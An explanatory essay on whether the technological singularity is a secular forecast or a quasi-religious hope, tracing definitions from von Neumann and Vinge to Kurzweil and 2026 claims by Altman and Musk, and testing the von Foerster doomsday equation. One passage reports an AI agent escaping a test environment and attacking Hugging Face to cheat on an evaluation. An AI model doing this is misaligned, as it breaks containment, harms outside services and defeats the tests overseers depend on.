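# Is the technological singularity a secular event or a quasi-religious hope?

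## What is the technological singularity, and what is the dispute about it?

The technological singularity is a break in human history that some writers expect technology to cause, most often by producing artificial or enhanced minds that far exceed the best human ones. These writers disagree about what the break would be. GreaterWrong's *Singularity*, an online glossary entry, follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in sorting them into three schools: some mean ever faster technological change taken to its extreme, some mean the point past which nobody can predict events, and some mean a feedback loop in which clever machines design cleverer ones.

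A second disagreement is about whether belief in the singularity is secular or religious. Advocates treat the singularity as a natural event that people can forecast and perhaps steer. Critics think it restates an old religious hope, for the end of the world and eternal life, in the vocabulary of computing. The dispute had begun by the late 1990s, long before any machine could converse well, and has continued through several changes in what people expect of computers.

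### A word from mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value. Take the quantity 1/(10 − t), with t in years. It starts at 0.1 and takes nine years to reach 1. It then reaches 10 when a tenth of a year remains and 100 when a hundredth remains. At year ten the denominator is zero and the formula has no value. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The more familiar exponential growth, however fast, does not produce a singularity in this strict sense. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, but its size is always finite.

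A formula can have a singularity without anything in the world becoming infinite. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, a reference article on the theme in science fiction, gives the black hole as the physical example. Theorists' models squeeze all of its mass into a vanishingly small volume, where the calculated gravity approaches infinity and the results stop making physical sense. Many physicists conclude that the theory no longer applies there. When people apply the word to history, it can therefore mean either that some quantity, such as inventions per year, shoots upward, or that the models people use to think about the future stop working.

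The first person on record as talking this way about history is the mathematician John von Neumann, and the record is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. Ulam wrote that this acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue. His account of the conversation is a single sentence that gives no date, does not mention thinking machines, and leaves unclear which man supplied the word "singularity".

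The surrounding pages clarify the remark a little. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things, so machinery was not the only discontinuity he had in mind. Just after it, Ulam mentions his friend's taste for ironical comments on history in a mathematician's terms. He also says von Neumann drew political forecasts from an enormous knowledge of the past, by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a technique for extending a function from a region where mathematicians know it into one where they do not, and a singularity is the kind of point where the technique fails. Near an essential singularity, in the technical sense, a function varies so wildly that it comes as close as one likes to every possible value, whereas near an ordinary blow-up it simply grows without limit. If von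 Neumann meant the phrase technically, he was talking about unpredictability more than infinite speed, but he may have used "essential" only in its everyday sense.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In a 1965 article, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism that he called an "intelligence explosion." He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought it beyond question that this would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good includes an even stronger claim from the article, that human survival depends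 on building such a machine early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied von Neumann's word to Good's mechanism. According to his own list of his essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first attempted the subject in print in an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* for January 1983. The text that spread was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he gave ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he argued that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. He saw four routes to it: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

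Vinge quoted both von Neumann and Good but thought neither had gone far enough. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". In his view, Good had foreseen runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because it marks a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Two years later he told *Wired* magazine, in an interview archived by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

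Vinge worried about the singularity and did not write as if he were awaiting salvation. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome and suggested that there might be scarier ones. He admitted that, despite his "rampant technological optimism", he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away rather than twenty.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and changed its emphasis. The Kurzweil Library's text of the book defines the singularity as a period, rather than a point, when technological change is so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He set the date at 2045. He called this epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian", though the answers on the book's website lean heavily toward the utopian. There Kurzweil expects intelligent nanorobots,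 machines on the scale of molecules, to work inside human bodies and throughout the environment, overcoming pollution and poverty and greatly lengthening life. He also expects humans to merge with the superhuman beings that Vinge thought might leave humanity behind.

In *The singularity is officially over* (The Hypothesis, 2022), the science writer and novelist Annalee Newitz called the singularity "no longer a helpful model for thinking about the future" and grouped it with cyberpunk fiction as a vision of tomorrow that now feels like the past. Newitz expected AI to make a few people very rich, but not to open a new phase of existence. In July 2026, however, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Altman added that he saw one continuous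 exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is quite different from what Vinge had meant by the term.

### The Rapture for nerds

The best-known insult to the idea, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The Rapture is a belief widespread among American evangelical Protestants that Christ will lift the faithful, both the living and the resurrected dead, out of this world to meet him. In the most popular version, everyone else stays behind for the disasters of the last days. Cosma Shalizi (1999) was already using the phrase to describe the Singularity in a review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later called a book *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

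MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's online conversation *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), Stross said that MacLeod reported picking it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where. Another participant identified the speaker in the novel as Ellen Ngwethu, who is mocking the Outwarders, the book's posthuman faction. The line therefore may not express MacLeod's own considered view.

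Still, the joke has a recognisable basis. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2009), a question-and-answer blog post about the singularity on it.gen.nz, takes the joke to be aimed at enthusiasm for uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a machine. The post says people might want immortality, freedom from a decaying body, the ability to be in many places at once, and much faster thought. The first two are very old promises. The likeness to the Rapture is clear when they are combined with a sudden event, expected soon, that divides history into a before and an after.

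Other critics make the comparison seriously. In the introduction to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview in Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan said he was astonished by smart people who believe preposterous things. His two examples were Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan compares the two men's beliefs because he finds both incredible, whether or not their content is similar.

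Yudkowsky (2000) had already given the advocates' reply bluntly in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what supporters of the Singularity stand for, when he called it "a natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He distinguished technology from magic by how a thing is done, such as by pressing a button rather than chanting a spell. He called an event natural if it happens because people make it happen, rather than because fate or moral necessity requires it. He left people free to believe that the Singularity would set off the biblical Armageddon, but asked those who did to keep the two terms separate, and to call themselves Armageddonists if Armageddon was what they were really working for.

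The same document also has a principle headed "Apotheosis", which holds out the possibility of endless life and unlimited growth for every human being. Yudkowsky allowed that this future might be unattainable, and he has since disowned the text. On his website he calls all his material from 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", complains that the word "Singularity" has acquired unsavoury connotations, and tells readers to forget it. But he was not alone in pairing button-pushing with eternal life. SF Encyclopedia describes the outcome usually expected in fiction as "a kind of Transcendence stripped of mysticism", a phrase that either side of the dispute could cite in its favour.

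Yudkowsky and MacLeod are largely talking about different things. Yudkowsky's denial is about the cause of the event, which he says will be people and machines rather than a god, while MacLeod's joke is about what the believers hope for. People could have a religious sort of longing for a wholly natural event. The singularity could also turn out to be a fantasy even if nothing about it were religious.

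### Forecast, appraisal and commitment

The phrase "believing in the singularity" covers at least three attitudes. One is a forecast of how likely the event is and when it will come. Another is an appraisal of the event as good or bad. The third is a commitment to bring the event about, shape it or stop it.

A person can expect the singularity, hope for it, or commit to bringing it about without doing the other two. Good came close to simply forecasting it in a 1959 report, quoted by the researcher Pablo Stafforini. He wrote that an "explosion" will clearly occur, and that whether it brings Utopia or the extermination of the human race will depend on how the machines handle the problem. Stross has roughly the opposite attitude, since he likes the prospect but does not expect it. In the conversation with Doctorow and colleagues, he said it would be "kind of cool" if everyone went off to "AI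 heaven" tomorrow, but he called himself a sceptic and would not call himself an optimist. Someone could also have the commitment alone. A programmer might join a project to build superhuman AI because the problem is interesting, while thinking the project unlikely to succeed and never having decided whether success would be good.

Different evidence bears on each attitude. A trend in computer hardware can strengthen or weaken a forecast, but it cannot show that anyone ought to welcome the result. An appraisal depends on what would happen to people afterwards and on what one thinks a good life is. Commitment also depends on whether effort makes any difference. Vinge held that no government will prevent the Singularity if it can happen, but that people can still set its initial conditions, just as a small push can decide how an avalanche starts.

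Calling belief in the singularity religious also means different things depending on whether the target is a forecast or a commitment. Critics who say it of a forecast mean that the forecasters based their probabilities on hope. Critics who say it of a commitment are describing how a group of people behave, and that description could be true even if the singularity happened when the group expected it.

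Believers rarely keep the three apart. In the Kurzweil Library's text, Kurzweil shifts within a few lines of his definition from what will happen to the claim that truly understanding it changes one's view of life in general. Yudkowsky noticed the same shift. He wrote that someone who expects only an economic boom that ends poverty should probably divide their efforts much as someone who expects every human to become a godlike being would. But he conceded that, in practice, the dream of the Singularity is "powerful enough to alter the mind that contains it".

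## Which events count as a singularity under each definition?

Two people can agree on every fact about a decade and still disagree about whether it included a singularity, because an event can meet one definition and fail another. Kurzweil would look at how fast and how deeply technology had changed human life. Good would ask whether anyone had built a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity. Vinge, at least in his early statements, would ask whether people could still foresee what was coming.

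### The three schools

The division into accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion comes from a short essay by Yudkowsky (2007). For each school, he gave a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

The core claim of accelerating change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, and that people expect too little change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. The entry on the singularity at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, lists some of the curves that this school extrapolates: Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain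 scans.

The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary around a black hole that light cannot escape. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a technology which improves on those brains will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future after such minds is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level.

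Good proposed the intelligence explosion as a mechanism. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces superintelligence before reaching physical limits. Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in this school.

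He thought the core claims supported one another, though he did not explain why. If technology is speeding up, people will build machines or implants that improve on human intelligence sooner. The resulting minds would speed technology up further, and would probably take it in directions that people today would struggle to imagine.

The strong claims conflict because each is a confident statement about the same period. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099. The strong event horizon claim implies that this forecast is worthless, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind, while the strong explosion claim implies that it is too slow, because progress will by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The event horizon and explosion claims also conflict, although Yudkowsky did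 not work this pair out, because anyone who says that the new minds will quickly succeed in designing still better minds has already predicted a good deal about how they will behave.

Yudkowsky also wanted a definition to come with an argument. An old FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it slows down. He objected that nothing follows from this. There may well be such a year, but the definition gives no reason to care which one it is. He had even less patience with people who dismissed the whole subject as "geek religion".

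For Vinge, the event is the arrival of superhuman minds, and the loss of foresight is one of its effects. Yudkowsky listed him as the advocate of the event horizon, which fits what Vinge told *Wired* about things being unknowable but fits his papers less well. In 1993 Vinge made superhuman minds, rather than von Neumann's ordinary progress, the essence of the Singularity. Progress without such minds, he wrote, would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) named the essential change as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". He listed the printing press, agriculture, fire and Ulam's idea that progress might become incomprehensibly complex and rapid as different kinds of change to compare with the Singularity. In his account the rules change, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable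 than before".

It is also unclear how superhuman a mind must be to count. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of it would produce any human insight. A very fast but otherwise ordinary mind is therefore a borderline case. In a September 1998 message about uploaded human minds, Vinge said that the uploads would not become much greater within themselves, but that to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist".

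### Four imaginary worlds

Four imaginary worlds help to compare the definitions. In the Boom world, no mind surpasses the best human minds, but automated factories build more automated factories, and output doubles every year and then every six months. In the Oracle world, a machine far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, while the economy keeps growing at 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. The Runaway world has both the machine and the accelerating growth, and the Everyday world has neither.

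| World | Accelerating change | Superintelligence | Intelligence explosion | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | Yes | No | No | Not for Vinge's reason |
| Oracle | No | Yes | Only if the machine designs better successors | Yes, if Vinge's argument is sound |
| Runaway | Yes | Yes | Only if the machine designs better successors | Yes, if Vinge's argument is sound |
| Everyday | No | No | No | Not for Vinge's reason |

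The Boom world is less far-fetched than it sounds. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman imagined people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", after which the robots would mine, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. No step in that loop requires more intelligence than a good engineer has. The result would fit the wording of Kurzweil's definition, which requires fast, deep change that irreversibly transforms human life, although Kurzweil himself expects intelligent machines to be involved. Vinge would not count it as a singularity, only as the glut of riches he described.

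People disagree about whether the Oracle world could exist for long. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which the economist Robin Hanson organized in 1998, collects arguments on this question. Max More expected a surge rather than a break, because even a real superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Hanson argued that a single jump in intelligence would make some kinds of production cheaper and raise output once, but need not make output grow faster afterwards. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) makes a similar point, that even if an intelligence explosion took place inside the laboratories, companies would still have to redesign how they work, and workers would have to decide when to trust the machines. These arguments support a delay, but they do not show that the economy would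 keep growing at 3% with such a machine in it. Still, a delay of twenty years would be long enough for Vinge and a growth economist to disagree about whether the singularity had come.

In 1993, Vinge had sketched a version of the Everyday world in which designers fail to automate the complexity of their own work, hardware stops improving, and some very powerful machines exist but never "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. He borrowed the picture from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted something similar in 1969 but conceded that transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his prediction.

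The unpredictability column is harder to fill in than the others, which can mostly be settled by a description of the machines and the economy. Whether the future is unpredictable also depends on who is predicting, what they are predicting, and how far ahead. An economist in the Oracle world could forecast next year's output quite well, while a war in the Everyday world could make every existing forecast wrong.

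### The point past which nobody can predict

Vinge's early evidence for an event horizon came from his own field, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories consistent with known science, had once set their galactic empires millions of years in the future. By the 1980s, he wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Whether the writers' difficulty is evidence about the future itself depends on what caused it.

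One objection is that much of the world is already unpredictable without anyone calling it a singularity. Weather forecasts lose most of their value after about two weeks because small measurement errors grow. Share prices are hard to predict because traders act on any promising forecast and so move the price. In the 1998 discussion, Alexander Chislenko made a related suggestion that most people had already reached the point of unpredictability, since they had never had a working model of their civilisation. He preferred to speak of a horizon, which is always relative to a particular observer.

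A defender of the definition can reply that the unpredictability must have a particular cause. The future after the singularity is supposed to be unpredictable because minds far better than the forecaster's are running it, whereas storms and markets are unpredictable for other reasons. This excludes storms and markets, but it makes superintelligence part of the definition and turns unpredictability into a claim about how superintelligence would affect forecasting.

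Several writers criticized that claim in 1998. Nick Bostrom pointed out that it means people lack knowledge of the later world and cannot get any. If so, they have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they cannot tell what any present action would lead to. This conflicts with Vinge's view that people can set the initial conditions. Michael Nielsen observed that predicting something usually means giving some outcomes a higher probability than others, rather than being certain of one. Physics already allows such predictions, since a superintelligence presumably could not send signals faster than light either. Hanson denied that superhuman minds would be as far beyond human understanding as humans are beyond that of goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and have sciences of the mind to help them. He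 expected prediction to get gradually harder further into the future, as it always has, with no point at which it suddenly becomes impossible.

A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict with some confidence that it will win. In the rating system that chess federations use, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the available points, and an onlooker weaker than both can use that figure. The futurist group Transpolitica argues similarly in *What is the Singularity?* that people can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions beyond present conception, and can therefore expect profound change.

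The reply works for chess because everyone knows Deep Blue is trying to win. An onlooker who did not know whether a program was playing to win, to lose or to make a pretty pattern could infer very little about the result from its strength. So a forecaster needs to know a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom thought this might be possible, because its values would come from its builders unless they made a serious mistake. That is a large exception. Someone who doubts that builders can reliably give a machine the values they intend has a good reason, different from Vinge's, to expect a period that cannot be predicted. The cause would be the builders' poor control over the machine's goals, and even a cleverer forecaster could not predict the outcome without knowing those goals.

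Vinge softened his position in response to this criticism. In the September message he claimed only that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than it used to be. He said he liked to speculate about the world afterwards, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson had already accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object much to the milder phrase. By the end he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans arrive.

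A forecasting test could refute the strong version, which says that the future beyond the singularity is absolutely unpredictable. Suppose forecasters predict the answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions about the world ten years after the singularity, chosen so that guessing would get half of them right. If the strong version is true, the forecasters should do no better than guessers. A score of eighty would refute it, but a score of fifty would not confirm it, because the forecasters might just be bad at forecasting.

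But someone has to decide when the ten years begin. If failed prediction is the only mark of the singularity, a score of eighty shows only that the singularity has not happened yet, and no score can count against the definition. If people date the event by some other sign, such as the first superintelligence, the test could refute the claim that superintelligence makes events unpredictable, but they are no longer using unpredictability as the definition.

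Vinge's list of possibilities has the same weakness. Besides a fast and a slow transition, it includes the case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)", but no observer could tell a singularity that didn't happen from one that wasn't recognizable. Michael Lorrey went further in a message that den Otter (1998) quoted on the Extropians' list. He argued that as people approach the horizon, their intelligence grows, and with it their power to imagine what comes next, so the horizon recedes. "It will NEVER be reached," he wrote. The milder claim, that progress will become less understandable, is at least about something people could observe, namely whether experts understand a superintelligence's inventions about as well, and as soon, as they understood earlier ones. But Vinge did not say how much less understanding he expected, which makes this version easy to accept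 and difficult to test.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Altman began *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is not what Vinge or Yudkowsky meant by such a boundary. If Altman meant the limit of foresight, he contradicted himself by filling the rest of the post with predictions. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and he was confident that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wrote that humanity was "close to building" superintelligence, which implies that it did not yet exist. His claim was therefore false by his own account if the singularity is defined as either the limit of foresight or the arrival of superintelligence.

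Sam Altman called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement," though he granted that this differs from a system updating its own code completely autonomously. If this counts as the start of an intelligence explosion, then the singularity began decades ago, when engineers started using computers to design better computers.

Under the accelerating-change definition, his claim that we are past the horizon is empty because of how he describes progress. He wrote that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. This is true of an exponential curve, which grows by the same factor over any ten years and so has no horizon to pass.

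When Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", reporters had to supply the definition. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the milestone as AI that can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explained it as AI that surpasses humans. Altman's sentence cannot mean both, and the two claims were not equally close to being true. Axios reported that AI models had begun to automate research by August, but that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, and that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement.

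Days before the podcast came out, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez asked Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, about the incident. Jackson said the singularity would require an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that this "didn't happen at all". None of the three schools requires this kind of independence. Good's ultraintelligent machine would count even if it were perfectly docile. The escape is therefore weak evidence either way, because it bears on whether people can control AI systems, and a system can be hard to control without being superintelligent.

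Elon Musk has made the announcement more often than Altman. In January 2026, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). Nobody can see past an event horizon or come back across it, and Musk had the second property in mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to such talk in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people could still shut AI off, and that greed was the main reason they did not. He and Musk disagree if "no return" means that people cannot turn back, but they may not if it means that people will not.

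Musk's January claim was premature under the superintelligence definition, judging by his own timetable. At Davos that month, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026 and would arrive no later than 2027 (The Star, *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here*, 2026). In early February he again saw the beginning of the singularity, this time in a social network for AI agents (Ma, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, 2026). By late July he was arguing that AI "is already superhuman at many things", as quoted by Axios. That was true, but pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, and Good and Vinge required much more than superhuman ability at many things.

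Musk finally made a definite claim on 22 November 2026. *Welcome to the Singularity*, a web forum post by srmanuel (2026), relays a Ticker News report that Musk had written "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". It also describes another post in which Musk greeted the singularity because a new version of Tesla's self-driving software was supposedly 25 times safer. If he meant what Good and Vinge meant, the truth of the first statement depends on what AI systems can do across nearly all intellectual work, and safer driving is only one skill.

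Marcus checked each definition and found that none had been met. As far as he knew, none of the chief executives had said what they meant by "singularity". He tested Good's definition with ten feats that he thought an AI as good as the best humans should manage, taken from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He counted no more than two that systems at the time could do. He made the count soon after Altman's July remark, so it is weak evidence about the systems of the winter. He preferred the wording of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said that humanity was standing in the "foothills" of the singularity. That wording places the singularity in the future, so it does not require it to have begun under any of the definitions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the word and speaks of "the AI exponential", which commits him only to the acceleration.

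These announcements are hard to refute partly because the speakers have a gradual transition in mind. In his 2005 talk Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose exact beginning and end are perhaps "a matter of debate". A hard takeoff would be obvious without an announcement. Altman's gentle singularity is a soft takeoff. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts it with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, but Vinge listed Kurzweil's book among the soft takeoffs, and Kurzweil himself defined the singularity as a period. Almost any year can be called the beginning of a soft takeoff. Vinge recalled in 1998 that a man at a 1982 AI conference, on hearing a version in which humanity and its machines gradually merge into a larger intelligence, said he figured it had happened centuries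 ago.

The best-supported claim is that a single field has accelerated. In late November 2026, Musk answered "Yes" when a video's author asked whether the singularity had arrived. *Elon Musk coincide* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, gives the video's figures, which show that 149 of the 333 mathematical problems solved since 1880 were solved in 2026. The other 184 average little more than one a year, so the rate for 2026 is over a hundred times the earlier average. Even if the choice of problems favors recent years, the jump is very large and supports the core claim of accelerating change in mathematics. It does not show that technology as a whole has sped up in the same way, or that the rate will keep rising once mathematicians and machines have worked through the problems on the list.

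## Can a singularity of accelerating change be tested?

The jump in solved mathematical problems in 2026 shows one field speeding up. Whether such a speed-up could lead to a singularity depends on the curve it follows. One candidate curve has been publicly tested against human population size for more than sixty years.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity N grows exponentially if it increases by a fixed share of itself every year. This is written dN/dt = rN, where dN/dt is the yearly increase and r is the growth rate. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size. The curve stays finite and has no special date. On a graph it seems to lie flat for a long time and then bend sharply upward, but the place of the bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Redrawing the graph twenty years later with a taller axis moves the bend further to the right.

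Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so that a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Then dN/dt = aN², where N is the population and a is a constant. It follows that 1/N falls by a every year. It starts at 1/N₀, where N₀ is the initial population, and reaches zero after 1/(aN₀) years, when N becomes infinite. The full solution is N = N₀/(1 − aN₀t).

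If a village of 100 people grows at a constant 1% a year, it has about 270 people after a century. If the growth rate starts at 1% but rises in proportion to the population, the population doubles in 50 years, doubles again in the next 25 and again in the next 12.5, and becomes infinite in year 100.

A claim of hyperbolic growth is unusually easy to test because it implies both a date for the singularity and how fast the quantity should grow in every year before then. Researchers can therefore check the claim before that date arrives.

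### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made the most famous claim of this kind in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*. They started from the usual model of a population in a limited space, in which crowding slows growth until numbers level off. That model suits fruit flies in milk bottles, but they argued that people, unlike flies, can communicate and form coalitions, to the point where humanity as a whole plays a game against nature. A larger coalition may play it better, so their model let the growth rate rise with the population.

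They gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and chose the constants that brought the curve closest to them. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The authors had left the exponent open, and it came out so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of it. The date at which the formula becomes infinite, late in 2026, had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

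They also reported that, with the population data of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They ran the formula backwards for fun. It gave a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it put the first human being 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

The table sets the formula beside United Nations estimates of the real population. The last column gives the yearly growth that the formula requires.

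| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For more than thirty years, the real population was slightly above the formula's prediction. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The prediction overtook the real population around 1995, and by 2025 it was nearly twelve times the real figure.

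The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that it peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. Smil (1998) reports a rate of 1.48% a year for the early 1990s, when the formula required almost 2.9%. A population can stay close to its predicted size long after its growth rate has fallen below the prediction, especially if it was larger than predicted to begin with. This lag probably explains why writers date the failure so differently. The historian Alan MacEachern puts it at about 1993, which is right for the number of people, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says that the divergence was evident from the late 1970s, which is about right for the rate.

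The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, so an uneventful Friday in November 2026 did not by itself refute the fit. It was refuted by the gap between the formula and the actual population, which has grown since the 1990s. Even if one moves the date to 2032 and keeps the other constants, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025, three times the actual number. The formula was bound to fail before its date, because growth of 53% a year would need at least one birth for every two people alive, counting men, children and the elderly.

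### Forecast or warning?

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that the equation was never meant as a forecast. He was responding to a retrospective in *Science* by Javier Birchenall, which by Rocha's account credited the model with originality and early successes and recorded its eventual failure. Rocha knew von Foerster and had discussed the doomsday paper with him. He says that its aim was to show, tongue in cheek, how hopeless it is to assume that the future will behave like the past, and to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

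Von Foerster's papers support the idea of a performance. MacEachern (2026), who has read them, notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He and his co-authors had first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, but later changed this to "be squeezed". Von Foerster was himself taken in by a deadpan letter about the article. He wrote a withering answer, learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite his reply.

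The article can be read as a warning or as a prediction. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two thousand years, and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat to hold the population steady. But it also says that doomsday can be predicted to within about ten years, and that technology will keep up with human numbers for at least three more generations.

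"If growth continues along this curve, it becomes infinite in 2026" is arithmetic, so no event could refute it. "Growth will continue along this curve" is a forecast, and it was false. This distinction matters for every later singularity of this type. In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then, although no world authority set up a "peoplo-stat" to control population. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

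The physicist Victor Yakovenko defends the curve itself in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He plots 1/N, the inverse of world population, against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls toward zero. With modern data, the line is close to straight from about 1800 to 2000 and, if extended, would reach zero in 2030, near the original date. But the pattern holds only from about 1700. Before that, population followed a much slower growth curve, so the two thousand years of regularity that impressed von Foerster and his colleagues were partly an artifact of sparse data.

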